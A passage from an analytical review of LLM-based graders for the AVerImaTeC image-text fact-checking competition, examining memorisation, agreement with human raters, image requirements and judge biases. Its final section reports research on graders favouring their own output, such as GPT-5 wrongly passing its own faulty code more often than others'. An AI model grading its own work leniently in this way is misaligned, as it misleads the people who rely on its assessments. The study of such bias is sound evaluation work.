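This is a particular concern for HUMANE and AIC CTU, whose models wrote each question and its answer in a single step. Cao and colleagues note that these answers could come from the models' memory instead of the retrieved pages. This seems possible because the baseline without web search occasionally produced correct evidence about the place or event in a picture, probably because the model had seen the picture during training. That baseline used models with about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones can probably recall more.

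To look for an effect of memory, Cao and colleagues divided the test claims at January 2025, when the training data for HUMANE's model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ended:

| System | 330 earlier claims | 22 later claims |
|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.530 | 0.636 |
| AIC CTU | 0.333 | 0.545 |
| XxP | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| REVEAL | 0.242 | 0.136 |
| fv | 0.149 | 0.273 |
| Baseline | 0.109 | 0.182 |

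Six of the seven scores are higher on the later claims. If the systems relied heavily on having seen the claims before, those scores should be lower. Cao and colleagues suggest that they are higher because evidence about recent events is easier to find.

There are only 22 later claims, so each one changes a score by 4.5 percentage points. HUMANE's score of 0.727 corresponds to 16 claims, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87, which includes its score on the earlier claims. The seven rows are not independent tests, because every system answered the same 22 claims. If those claims happened to be easy, most of the scores would rise together, which could hide a drop caused by the models having no memory of the later claims. The other systems used different models, whose training data may have ended at different times.

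Splitting claims by date tests whether a model benefits from having been trained on the claim or its fact-check, but even a large set of later claims can't rule out that the model learned the underlying facts in training. For example, a rumour from February 2025 can use a photograph from 2015, and the model may have learned who is in it. To test for this, researchers could run the same system with and without the retrieved pages, and have people check whether each cited page supports the statement it is cited for.

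## How well the scores agree with people on image-text claims

Before the 2026 competition, the image-text grader had been tested only on evidence written by people. The competition produced evidence from real systems, and Cao and colleagues had people rate a sample of it. The raters agreed with each other more than with the grader's scores.

### Who rated what

The raters came from the competing teams. Cao and colleagues took evidence for 25 claims from each of the five teams that had written papers about their systems: HUMANE, ADA-AGGR, AIC CTU, XxP and REVEAL. They chose samples so that the grader's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two teams rated each sample independently, which gave 250 ratings. Raters saw the claim, its images and details such as its date, along with the system's evidence and the reference evidence.

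The 2026 raters scored coverage and relevance from 0 to 5. The 2024 competition on written claims had used a scale from 1 to 5, on which Schlichtkrull and colleagues defined a coverage of 1 as none of the reference, 3 as about half, 4 as most and 5 as everything. The 2026 raters also had to consider images, and their instructions were to lower the coverage rating if a reference statement had an image that the system's evidence did not reflect.

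The paper reports 100 claims, although five teams with 25 claims each make 125. Both figures can be right if some claims were in more than one team's sample. Independent random draws from the 352 test claims would give about 108 different claims. The calculations below use 125 pieces of evidence.

It is less clear who did the rating. The paper reports that all five teams took part, but its acknowledgements list people from only four, with none from HUMANE. The raters' identity matters because they had built rival systems and may have preferred evidence that looked like their own.

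### Agreement on coverage and relevance

| | Coverage, ρ | Coverage, r | Relevance, ρ | Relevance, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.499 | 0.516 | 0.529 | 0.578 |
| Between people and the grader | 0.310 | 0.325 | 0.319 | 0.355 |

Across 125 pieces of evidence, the grader's coverage scores correlate with people's at r = 0.325 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.47), while people's scores correlate with each other at 0.516 (0.37 to 0.63). The intervals overlap, but both correlations come from the same evidence, so a test for correlations that share a rater is more suitable. That test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for coverage and 0.01 for relevance. The grader probably agrees with people less than they agree with each other, though the result for coverage is not overwhelming.

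Cao and colleagues call the agreement between people (r = 0.516) relatively high, but almost half of the variation in a single person's ratings is still noise or opinion that the other rater does not share.

On image-text claims, the grader's scores correlate about as well with relevance ratings as with coverage ratings, which is odd because evidence recall is meant to measure coverage. In the 2025 competition on written claims, the correlation was higher for coverage (0.404) than for relevance (0.244). Raters in 2026 may have given high coverage ratings to any evidence that settled the claim, even if it didn't match the reference.

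### How much of the gap is noise

Noise in the human ratings limits how closely any grader can correlate with them. If Cao and colleagues used single ratings for the reported correlations, the ratings' reliability is 0.516, and a grader with no errors would reach a correlation of √0.516 = 0.72. Correcting the actual grader's correlation of 0.325 for this noise gives 0.325 / 0.72 = 0.45. If they averaged each pair of ratings first, the reliability rises to 0.68 and the corrected correlation is 0.39. The paper does not specify which method they used.

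If the raters shared a habit, such as ignoring missing pictures, both corrections treat that habit as correct and count the grader's departures from it as errors.

The grader's scores are also noisy. Jung and colleagues graded 152 claims five times, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.014 across the five runs. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.17 for a single claim, if claims vary independently. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, so the grader's reliability in the human evaluation would be about 1 − (0.17 / 0.29)² = 0.65. Correcting the correlation for noise in both the human ratings and the grader's scores gives 0.325 / √(0.516 × 0.65) = 0.56.

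This figure is rough because it comes from only five runs on one system's evidence. It suggests that grading each claim five times and averaging the scores might raise r from 0.325 to about 0.38, which would still leave most of the disagreement.

The even spread of scores may also overstate the grader's agreement with people, because a wide range usually raises a correlation. The effect is probably small here because most claims have about three reference statements, so recall already varies widely in ordinary use, taking values of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

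### Are images the cause?

Cao and colleagues conclude that grading against a reference works for written evidence but is substantially less reliable for image-text claims. Their results support this only weakly. For coverage, Spearman's ρ fell from 0.404 on written claims in 2025 to 0.310 on image-text claims in 2026. With 198 and 125 pieces of evidence, that drop is smaller than its standard error. The grading model, the raters and the systems also changed between the two years.

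The same caution applies to the comparison with evidence written by people, where the grader's r was 0.381. The drop to 0.325 is about half a standard error, so there may be no real difference.

The evidence that images make the grader less reliable comes mainly from the results for one team, HUMANE. The grader's scores for HUMANE's evidence had almost no correlation with human coverage ratings (ρ = 0.06, r = 0.04). The correlation was much higher for REVEAL's evidence (ρ = 0.575, r = 0.520). HUMANE had submitted only text, while many of the reference statements included the claim's image. Despite their instructions, raters often considered that image unnecessary and judged the text sufficient. Cao and colleagues think this is why the grader and the raters disagreed.

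The penalty must vary from claim to claim to affect the correlation, because taking the same amount off every HUMANE score would leave the correlation unchanged. Suppose HUMANE finds everything in the reference for two claims, and raters give both a 5. If all the reference statements for the first claim include a picture and none do for the second, a grader that requires pictures would score the first 0 and the second 1. The scores would then reflect how the annotators wrote the reference rather than the quality of the evidence.

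The grader probably rejected text-only evidence about a picture on some claims. It can't have done so on all of them, because HUMANE's overall recall would then be lower than 0.536.

XxP also relied on text-only evidence, so if missing pictures explain HUMANE's result, XxP's correlation should be low too, but the paper does not report it. A more direct check would be to attach the claim's image to HUMANE's statements about the picture, grade them again and see whether agreement improves.

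### How firm the contrast between teams is

With 25 pieces of evidence per team, the 95% interval for HUMANE's ρ runs from about −0.34 to 0.44, and REVEAL's from 0.23 to 0.79. A simple comparison of the two gives a p-value of about 0.05, but it doesn't account for Cao and colleagues singling out these teams after seeing the results. If the grader were equally good on all five teams, a gap this wide between the best and worst results would still appear about 28% of the time.

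Leaving out HUMANE raises the overall ρ from 0.310 to 0.369 and r from 0.325 to 0.392, as expected, but agreement on the other four teams is still well below the 0.516 between people. Text-only evidence from HUMANE therefore explains the low agreement only partly, at most.

The paper also reports lower agreement among people on HUMANE's evidence, and takes this as a sign that text-only evidence is inherently hard to judge against a reference with images. But only Spearman's ρ was lower than the overall figure, and only slightly (0.483 against 0.499). Pearson's r was much higher (0.655 against 0.516).

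A likely reason is that most of HUMANE's evidence got high ratings, with a few very low ones. Two raters who agree on the few failures will have a high r, even if they rank the many good pieces differently. The grader's r of 0.04 would then mean that it missed failures that people could see. Noisy human ratings are also a poor explanation for the grader's low r, since a perfect grader could reach 0.81 when people's r with each other is 0.655.

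### Should evidence repeat the claim's image?

The references contain the claim's image because annotators had to select an image whenever they asked a question about one, and they nearly always selected the claim's own. Cao and colleagues report that annotators used an image search for 53.9% of the questions.

One argument for requiring the image is that an evidence statement should make sense by itself. "Harris was with two supporters at the 2016 Pratham gala" could be true but unrelated to the photograph in the claim. Attaching the image makes clear which picture the statement is about, even when a claim has several.

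Evidence can often identify an image in words instead of including it. HUMANE's published example begins "The photograph shows 101-year-old Rosa Camfield", and the reference is clear because the claim has only one photograph. About three-quarters of the claims in the dataset have a single image. The organisers' guide, *AVerImaTeC Shared Task*, allows text-only evidence, so a team that followed it could reasonably expect not to lose points for leaving images out.

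Transparency is a better argument for including pictures, but it supports including the photographs found online, not another copy of the claim's image. HUMANE's system did use images internally. In the example that Jung and colleagues print, one step compares the claim's photograph with those found online and concludes that they are identical. The question-answer pairs in the example leave this comparison out, so a reader has to trust that the articles are about the same photograph. Including the article's photograph, with a link to the page, would let the reader check.

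Experiments by Upravitelev and colleagues on ADA-AGGR's system also suggest that finding evidence with images matters more than displaying them in detail. They used a version built on a small open model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the grader:

| Change to the system | Evidence score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.267 |
| Remove the search that uses only the claim's image | 0.270 |
| Remove the search that combines the image with text | 0.090 |
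| Shrink all images to one-eighth of their size | 0.273 |

The combined search was essential, while shrinking the images made almost no difference. The score may have dropped to 0.090 because the system found worse information or because it submitted fewer pictures for the grader to match, but the score alone can't distinguish between these causes.

Upravitelev and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, rate how much each part of the input helped or confused the choice of verdict. It rated retrieved text as the most helpful and the claim's own images as close to neutral. It rated retrieved images as helpful on average but sometimes very misleading. Because a model gave these ratings, they are weak evidence of what people would find useful.

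The raters seem to have the better case for claims with one image. A program can attach that image to every statement without examining it, so requiring the attachment would mostly test formatting. For claims with several images, a clear description could identify the right one as well as an attachment does.

The raters and the grader have to follow the same rule about images, whichever one the organisers choose. In 2026 the raters often did not follow the instruction about images, so part of the measured disagreement is about the rule rather than the quality of the evidence. Asking for two coverage ratings, one for the text alone and one that includes the images, would separate these two sources of disagreement.

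### Ranking the systems

Cao and colleagues find that people's ratings largely agree with the leaderboard. This table puts the average coverage ratings next to the official results:

| System | Human coverage (0–5) | Evidence recall | AVerImaTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 4.00 | 0.536 | 0.546 |
| AIC CTU | 3.84 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| ADA-AGGR | 3.50 | 0.463 | 0.537 |
| XxP | 2.36 | 0.270 | 0.256 |
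| REVEAL | 1.90 | 0.277 | 0.236 |

People ranked AIC CTU above ADA-AGGR, but it is below ADA-AGGR on the leaderboard. The other nine of the ten pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings, so Kendall's τ is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. A random ordering of the five systems would agree with the human ranking this well or better about 4% of the time.

The AVerImaTeC score also depends on verdicts, so evidence recall is the fairer comparison for an evidence grader. Recall also puts REVEAL slightly above XxP, so two pairs are in the wrong order and τ drops to 0.6. A random order would reach at least 0.6 about 12% of the time.

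The paper's table of human ratings lists AIC CTU second on the leaderboard and ADA-AGGR third. This order matches the human ratings perfectly but contradicts the main results table, so the disagreement between the leaderboard and the human ratings doesn't appear in that table. The organisers' guide has an extra entry, "teamName", in fifth place and REVEAL in sixth, while the paper omits that entry and puts REVEAL fifth. This difference does not change the order of the five teams that people rated.

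The reversal could be due to chance. If individual ratings varied about as much as in 2024, when their standard deviation was about 1.3, the difference of 0.34 between AIC CTU and ADA-AGGR is about one standard error. The difference of 1.14 between ADA-AGGR and XxP is much less likely to be due to chance.

The grader and the human raters disagree more seriously about AIC CTU's distance from the other teams than about its exact rank. People rated its evidence close to HUMANE's and far above XxP's, but the grader gave it a recall much closer to XxP's. This fits Ullrich and Drchal's suspicion that the grader expected images in a different form from their thumbnails. But AIC CTU's text also had an unusual format, with each question joined to its answer, so the ratings can't show whether the image format was the cause.

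The organisers chose samples with an even spread of grader scores, which complicates all of these comparisons. That spread is not typical of any team, so the averages do not describe a team's normal output. The paper also does not specify whether the spread was even within each team or only across the whole sample.

People gave HUMANE's sample an average score of 4.0 and REVEAL's 1.9. If each team's sample was spread evenly across the range of grader scores, both had an average grader score of about 0.5, and the same grader score would mean much better evidence from HUMANE than from REVEAL. That would be a serious bias, and it would help explain why the overall correlation is so low. Publishing the grader's average score for each team's sample would show whether the bias exists.

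### Agreement at high and low scores

Cao and colleagues also compare evidence with the lowest and highest grader scores:

| Group | ρ | r |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 0.305 | 0.351 |
| Highest scores | 0.347 | 0.370 |
| All evidence | 0.310 | 0.325 |

The paper concludes that the grader is slightly more reliable when it gives high scores, and suggests that this is why agreement is better on evidence written by people, which tends to be of high quality.

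According to the table's caption, the groups are evidence that scored 0 and evidence that scored 1. That can't be right, because a correlation is undefined when every score in a group is the same. Each group must have covered a range of scores, perhaps the lower or upper half.

Both groups have a higher correlation (r = 0.351 and 0.370) than the full sample (r = 0.325), which is strange because narrowing the range normally lowers a correlation. If human ratings rose steadily with the grader's scores, an overall r of 0.325 would imply an r of about 0.17 in each half. The difference between the groups is also far too small to mean anything with so few ratings, so the analysis gives no good reason to trust high scores more than low ones.

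The length limit may also have caused disagreement. It is 1,500 tokens for each piece of evidence in the paper, but 1,500 characters in the organisers' guide, about a quarter as much text. If the grader received the shorter version and raters read the whole passage, they were judging different evidence. This would most affect systems that submitted long passages, such as XxP.

### Would a stronger grader agree more?

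The official grader, Gemma 3 27B, is a fairly small open model. Much stronger multimodal models are now available, and they might make fewer mistakes when matching statements or comparing pictures. Upravitelev and colleagues graded their own system's evidence with Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaging three runs to reduce noise. Their scores don't show whether a stronger model grades more accurately, because they had no human ratings to compare them with and Gemini 2.0 Flash is an older model.

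Researchers could test several newer models by having them grade the 125 rated pieces of evidence with the same prompts, then comparing each model's correlation with the human ratings to Gemma's 0.325. A better model should improve the results for all the teams. It would not fix the disagreement about the claim's image, because a model that follows the rule more closely would reject more of the text-only evidence that people accept.

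## Agreement in other retrieval tasks with images and video

In the 2026 competition on AVerImaTeC, the grader's scores correlated at only 0.325 with people's coverage ratings. Researchers using similar graders for other image or video tasks often report much closer agreement, including correlations above 0.92. But most of those tasks have clearer answers than fact-checking does, and some of the tests used methods that make agreement look higher, so the better figures are weak evidence that the same graders would work well on fact-checking evidence.

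### Six tests

Two of the tests concern *relevance*, or whether a search result suits the query. In *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation*, Yang and Lin (2024) had models rate how well images illustrate sections of Wikipedia articles. In *Expanding Relevance Judgments for Medical Case-based Retrieval Task with Multimodal LLMs*, Pires, Nunes and Teixeira (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro decide whether medical articles, with their images, were relevant to a patient's case.

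In the other four, the grader assesses text that a system wrote after searching:

- Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, grade articles that a model writes from several videos. Their method is called MiRAGE.
- Ning, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MC-SEARCH*, grade answers to questions that take several searches for text and images.
- Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, check whether YouTube videos support the statements for which Gemini 2.5 Pro cites them.
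- Shi, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ViDR*, grade long research reports, partly on how well they use figures from their sources.

| Study | Grader | What people saw | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Lin | GPT-4V | The article section and the image | 9,818 pairs from 16 systems | κ = 0.08; τ = 0.40 for ranking systems |
| Pires and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | The case and the article | 202 judgments | About 80%; κ = 0.60 |
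| Martin and colleagues | Qwen3.5 | A written reference, or the videos | 3 systems on 10 topics | τ = 0.77 with the reference, 0.73 with the videos |
| Ning and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not specified | 100 answers | r = 0.93 for the combined score |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast | Not specified | 102 and 101 statements | 80.4% to 95.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | The report, its figures, and the grader's score and reasons | Apparently 32 reports | 60.4% "reasonable", 29.2% "partially reasonable" |

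These statistics measure different things, but some can be converted roughly to a common scale. When a person and a grader each use two labels about equally often, kappa is nearly the same as Pearson's r between the labels. On that basis, r is about 0.60 in the medical study and between about 0.61 and 0.90 in the audit of YouTube citations. The ViDR percentages cannot be converted to r because the raters did not give scores of their own.

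### An early test with low agreement

Yang and Lin's results show that agreement isn't always higher outside fact-checking. Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology labelled each image "non-relevant", "related" or "relevant" to its section, and GPT-4V rated the same images from 1 to 100. Yang and Lin then ranked the images by GPT-4V's rating and labelled roughly the bottom half "non-relevant", the next quarter "related" and the top quarter "relevant". This fixed the share of each label regardless of the assessors' choices, which may have lowered agreement.

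GPT-4V's labels also ranked systems poorly. They put about 70% of the pairs of systems in the same order as people's labels did (τ = 0.40). For comparison, Yang and Lin cite a 1998 study in which two sets of human judgments put 95% of pairs in the same order (τ = 0.9).

Some of the errors favoured one type of system, so a larger test set would not correct them. Several of the 16 systems used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. On a standard measure of the top ten results, the CLIP-based systems' average score was about 11% below that of the others when people labelled the results, but nearly twice that of the others when GPT-4V did.

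The experiment dates from January 2024, and current models would probably do better. But the task would still be hard to grade, because people can reasonably disagree about which picture best illustrates a text.

### Short answers and open-ended evidence

The questions in MC-Search leave much less room for disagreement. One includes a painting of the archangel Gabriel and asks which biblical scene it depicts, which museum holds it, when and for how much the museum bought it, and why the purchase mattered. The reference answer is that it depicts the Annunciation and that the Philadelphia Museum of Art bought it for $1,750 on 5 April 1899, in the artist's first sale to an American museum. A grader can check each detail, and the step that requires looking at the painting also has a written answer.

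Ning and colleagues also tried to give each question only one route to its answer. They used a model to find and remove other texts and images on the same topic that would have answered one of the steps. This largely avoids leaving in good evidence that the annotators did not record.

The correlations suggest that people find such answers easier to rate. The grader's accuracy scores correlated at 0.963 with people's. By the attenuation formula, a correlation that high requires the human ratings to have a reliability of at least 0.963² = 0.93. In the AVerImaTeC competition, noise in the human ratings limited even a perfect grader to a correlation of about 0.72.

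The type of task therefore explains much of the gap, but not all, since the AVerImaTeC grader's 0.325 is also far below 0.72. The calculation assumes that the MC-Search raters did not see the grader's scores beforehand, which the paper does not specify.

The spread of scores matters too. The MC-Search grader gives four scores, and their agreement with people varies:

| Score | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ | Mean difference | Limits of agreement |
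|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Coverage of key names and facts | 0.938 | 0.869 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Match with the reference steps | 0.928 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 0.606 | 0.820 | −0.02 | 0.68 |

Coherence has by far the lowest r, but the grader's errors on it were about as large as its errors on accuracy, since the limits of agreement are almost the same. The r for coherence is probably low because most answers were about equally coherent, while some were accurate and others plainly wrong. If people's accuracy scores had varied as little as their coherence scores, the same errors would have given an r of about 0.6 for accuracy too.

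The grader in the AVerImaTeC competition seems to have made larger errors. A narrow spread of scores can't explain the low correlation, because the organisers chose evidence with a wide range of grader scores.

### Samples with equal numbers of each label

In the medical study, people had judged 15,028 pairs of cases and articles and found only 709 (4.7%) relevant. For their test, Pires and colleagues chose up to three relevant and three irrelevant articles for each of 35 cases, which gave 97 relevant and 105 irrelevant judgments. The kappa from this balanced sample does not apply to the full collection.

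Suppose the model is right about 80% of relevant articles and 80% of irrelevant ones. On the balanced sample, its κ is about 0.60. If only 4.7% of the articles are relevant, it still agrees with people 80% of the time, but most of the articles it marks relevant are false alarms:

- It marks 0.8 × 4.7% + 0.2 × 95.3% = 22.8% of the articles relevant.
- Chance agreement is 0.047 × 0.228 + 0.953 × 0.772 = 74.6%.
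- Kappa is (0.80 − 0.746) / (1 − 0.746) = 0.21.

The real figure is probably higher than 0.21. Pires and colleagues then had the model judge more than 540,000 new pairs, and it marked only about 1% of them relevant, so it can't be wrongly marking 20% of irrelevant articles as relevant in general. However, many of the new articles were probably easy to reject, while the articles that people had judged were harder because earlier search systems had ranked them highly.

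Pires and colleagues point out that a κ of 0.60 is higher than most values between human judges in earlier years of the same competition, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.67 in 2011. The comparison is probably unfair to the human judges, because they were likely rating sets of articles that were mostly irrelevant.

The researchers also developed the model's prompts on the same 202 judgments they used to test it. Kappa rose from 0.51 with the simplest prompt to 0.60 with the best of the four, but the standard error was about 0.06, so some of that rise could be chance. The two best prompts included an example of a relevant article, and for 10 of the 35 cases that article was also in the test. This probably had little effect, because the model had already judged most of the examples relevant when the prompt did not include them.

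Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello balanced their samples by the grader's verdicts instead of people's. The grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had marked only about 5% of 11,943 statements as unsupported, so a random sample of 100 would have contained about five of these. They gave each of two annotators a sample in which the grader had marked about half the statements unsupported, which is a good way to check whether those verdicts are sound. The second annotator agreed with the grader on about 46 of the 51 statements it had marked unsupported and on all 50 it had accepted.

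The design is much less informative about unsupported statements that the grader missed. It missed none of the 46 that the second annotator identified, but 50 accepted statements are too few to rule out an error rate of 2%, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 95% of the full set. If 2% of those were unsupported, then in every 100 statements it would have missed 1.9 unsupported ones and correctly rejected about 4.5, so it would have found only 70% of the unsupported statements.

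All three graders agreed with the second annotator on at least 90% of the sampled statements, but their results differed widely across the full set. GPT-5.2 found 12.2% to 18.7% of statements unsupported, depending on the subject, while Gemini 3 Flash found only 3.8% to 6.0%. GPT-5.2 much more often flagged statements that exaggerated what a video said. Estimates of how often the search system misleads people would therefore depend heavily on the grader.

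Agreement also depended on the annotator, and was only 80.4% to 90.2% with the first. The two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 statements they both labelled, so the graders were not clearly worse than a second person.

### Raters who saw the grader's score

In the AVerImaTeC competition, people rated the evidence directly. Shi and colleagues instead showed three raters the grader's score and reasons, and asked whether the score was reasonable. The often-quoted 89.6% for the score on source figures combines "reasonable" (60.4%) and "partially reasonable" (29.2%) ratings. All the published percentages are consistent with a total of 96 ratings, which would be 32 reports with three raters each.

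Accepting a score is much easier than choosing the same score independently. The scale runs from 1 to 5 in half points, so it has nine possible scores. Suppose that raters' own scores would be spread evenly over all nine, and that raters accept any score within one point of their own. A grader that gave every report a 3 could not tell good reports from bad ones, but raters would still accept its score whenever their own was from 2 to 4, which is five times out of nine, or 56%. If most reports were of middling quality, nearly everyone would accept the 3.

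People who see a number first also tend to make judgments closer to it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. The grader's written reasons may strengthen this effect by drawing attention to whatever supports its score.

Raters may also have had little reason to dispute some of the scores. The grader is instructed to give a 1 for source figures to any report without a traceable source figure, and the four commercial systems in the study averaged between 1.00 and 1.02 on this measure. Shi and colleagues do not report how many of the sampled reports, if any, came from those systems.

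The researchers also had GPT-5.2 grade a set of reports three times, and its scores for source figures stayed within half a point for 95.8% of the reports. This shows only that the scores are repeatable. If raters had given their own scores before seeing the grader's, the researchers could have calculated a correlation to compare with other studies.

### Graders that scored their own model's output

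In MC-Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 100 answers, all from a system that also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models sometimes favour their own writing, but a constant bonus for all the answers would not have raised the correlation between the grader's scores and people's. It would have appeared in the average difference between those scores, which was only 0.11 for the combined score.

Ning and colleagues also had two models from other companies grade samples of the same system's answers. Gemini's combined scores correlated at 0.93 with GPT-5's and 0.91 with Qwen-VL-Plus's. The average differences were only 0.03 and 0.01 points, whereas the systems' average scores in the main test ranged from 1.3 to 3.6. There is little sign that Gemini favoured its own answers here.

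The audit of YouTube citations had a similar result. Gemini 3 Flash, from the same family as the search system, was more lenient than GPT-5.2. But Grok 4.1 Fast, from a different company, was about as lenient as Gemini and rated 3.7% to 6.5% of statements as unsupported.

Self-preference is a greater concern in ViDR, because GPT-5.2 scored reports by different models, including itself. It gave an average score of 3.94 to the version of the ViDR system that used GPT-5.2 and 3.74 to the one that used Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 may have written better reports or favoured its own. The human check doesn't show which, because the raters gave no scores.

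### Written references and direct checking

Much of the high agreement in these studies comes from comparing text with text. The graders in the YouTube audit received each video's transcript, title, description and upload date, but not the video itself. Such text costs little to grade, but it leaves out anything that nobody wrote down. The alternative is to give the grader the images or videos, which works only if the model can recognize what they show.

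Martin and colleagues tested both approaches on the same articles. They compared three ways of writing an article on each of ten topics: without videos, with relevant videos chosen in advance, and with five videos that a search system found. MiRAGE splits each article into small factual statements and calculates precision, the share of statements that are supported. One version checks the statements against a reference that people wrote. The other shows a multimodal model the relevant videos one at a time and counts a statement as supported if any single video supports it.

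People did both tasks too. Some compared the statements with the written reference, and others watched the videos. A further set of ratings covered the overall quality of each article. The table shows Kendall's τ between the two versions of MiRAGE and each set of human judgments, with two different models as the grader:

| Grader and source of support | People using the written reference | People watching the videos | Overall quality |
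|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, written reference | 0.77 | −0.07 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3.5, videos | −0.03 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| CLUE, written reference | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| CLUE, videos | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

With Qwen3.5, each version agreed well with the people who had done the same task and not at all with those who had done the other. A high correlation with people who used the reference therefore shows that the grader can compare texts, but not that the reference is a good substitute for the videos. BERTScore, an older measure of text similarity that does not check facts, reached a correlation of 0.78 with the people who used the reference.

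With just three systems, τ for a single topic can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1 unless there are ties, so the published values appear to be averages over the ten topics. A grader that ranked the systems at random would average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. The values of 0.77 and 0.73 are well above that, but the small positive and negative values could all be due to chance.

When people did the checking, precision based on the reference had an average τ of 0.50 with overall quality ratings, compared with 0.12 for precision based on the videos. This difference doesn't settle which method is better, because the instructions told the quality raters to judge factual accuracy by the reference. A true statement missing from the reference could therefore lower both the quality rating and the reference-based precision, which would make the written reference look better than it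 is.

Direct checking depends heavily on the model. With the videos as the source, replacing Qwen3.5 with CLUE, a smaller model, reduced τ with the people who watched them from 0.73 to 0.20. Martin and colleagues also tested how often models could tell whether a recording supported a statement. Half of the statements had support, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Model | Statements about what a video shows | Statements that draw on both picture and sound |
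|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.6% | Not tested |
| CLUE 3B | 74.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 50.5% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 22.1% | Not tested |

Even the best model was wrong about one statement in five. The models received only one frame every two seconds, at most 256 by 256 pixels, so they could easily miss a brief event or small text on the screen. Higher resolution and newer models should help but would cost more per statement. Perception may not be the only problem, since Qwen3.5 27B was right about only 73.3% of statements when the source was text. The text came from different datasets, though, and another model had supplied some of the labels.

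The method also did poorly on WikiVideo-25, a second set of articles based on videos, for which people rated only overall quality. Precision correlated weakly with those ratings, with a τ of 0.16 when Qwen3.5 used the reference and 0.05 when it used the videos. The good results on the first set may therefore depend on that set's systems and topics.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello measured what their text-only method missed by giving Gemini 3 Flash the videos as well. The text-only method had judged half of the 997 statements in their sample unsupported. With the videos, the grader accepted 62.6% of the sample, about 125 more statements than before. This suggests that roughly a quarter of the rejected statements had been wrongly rejected because the text lacked evidence found in the videos. The estimate is rough, because a second run without the videos might also have changed some verdicts, and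 nobody checked the new verdicts by hand.

The AVerImaTeC grader uses a written reference and also compares pictures, but it never checks whether a picture shows what the statement describes. Checking this directly could give credit for correct evidence that the annotators did not record. In the Harris example, a model might confirm from the photograph alone that she is standing between two people, but not that the photograph dates from 2016 or that the event was the Pratham gala. For those facts, the grader would also need the web page that the system cited.

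## Biases of models that judge text and images together

A grader that checks evidence directly against a photograph is useful only if its verdict depends on what the photograph shows. Researchers test this by removing, swapping or altering images and measuring how the scores change. Multimodal models also share several biases with text graders, some of which can affect evidence matching.

### Biases known from text graders

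When a model chooses the better of two answers, it may favour the first or the second because of its position. Norman and colleagues showed 21 models each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without this bias would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from half, and Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. If there were no ties, Qwen picked the same position in both orders for at least 38% of pairs, even though the answers had swapped places.

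This bias can't arise when a grader matches evidence to a reference, because there is no rival answer. But Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found a related bias when a model grades a single answer by choosing from a list of described scores. Models prefer some positions on the list. Xu and colleagues rotated the list so that each of five scores appeared equally often in each position, which means an unbiased model would choose every position 20% of the time. Gemma 3 27B, the official grader in the 2026 AVerImaTeC competition, chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% when it rated news summaries. Across the six models they tested, reordering the list changed which answer came top for 15% to 41% of prompts.

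The AVerImaTeC grader rates the similarity of two pictures from 0 to 10, and a score below 8 cancels the match. If a prompt described these scores from lowest to highest, a bias toward the last option would raise the ratings, and pictures that should fail would pass. The effect may be smaller when a prompt gives only the range.

Length can also sway a grader, probably because a longer answer looks more thorough even when it adds nothing. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this, with a correlation between length difference and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 models. That is surprisingly low, because good answers are often longer, so even a fair judge should show some correlation. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce values of about 0.02.

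One possible cause is how the bias is calculated. If the calculation records only which position won, showing each pair in both orders can cancel out a preference for length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead records whether the longer answer won. On that measure, most models preferred longer answers, and only Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) padded 200 answers with redundant sentences and found that some multimodal models strongly preferred the padded versions. The five models tested were more vulnerable to padding than to the order of the answers.

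In evidence matching, padding should earn nothing because the grader looks for particular facts.

Models also tend to favour their own output. One explanation, cited by Xu and colleagues, is that models prefer text they find predictable, as their own text usually is. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this bias in a task close to evidence matching, where the grader gives a yes-or-no verdict on one criterion at a time. In two of their datasets, a program could check every criterion, so they knew the correct verdicts. They divided the rate at which a model wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias.

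GPT-5's ratio on computer code was 20. Error rates as low as 2% and 0.1% would give that ratio, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 passed most of its own faulty code. Overall, 97% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-5 may also have misread the same problem both when it wrote the code and when it checked it. On a test of following instructions, only two of the 12 models had a ratio clearly above 1, and one of them, Gemma 3 27B, had a ratio of just 1.08.

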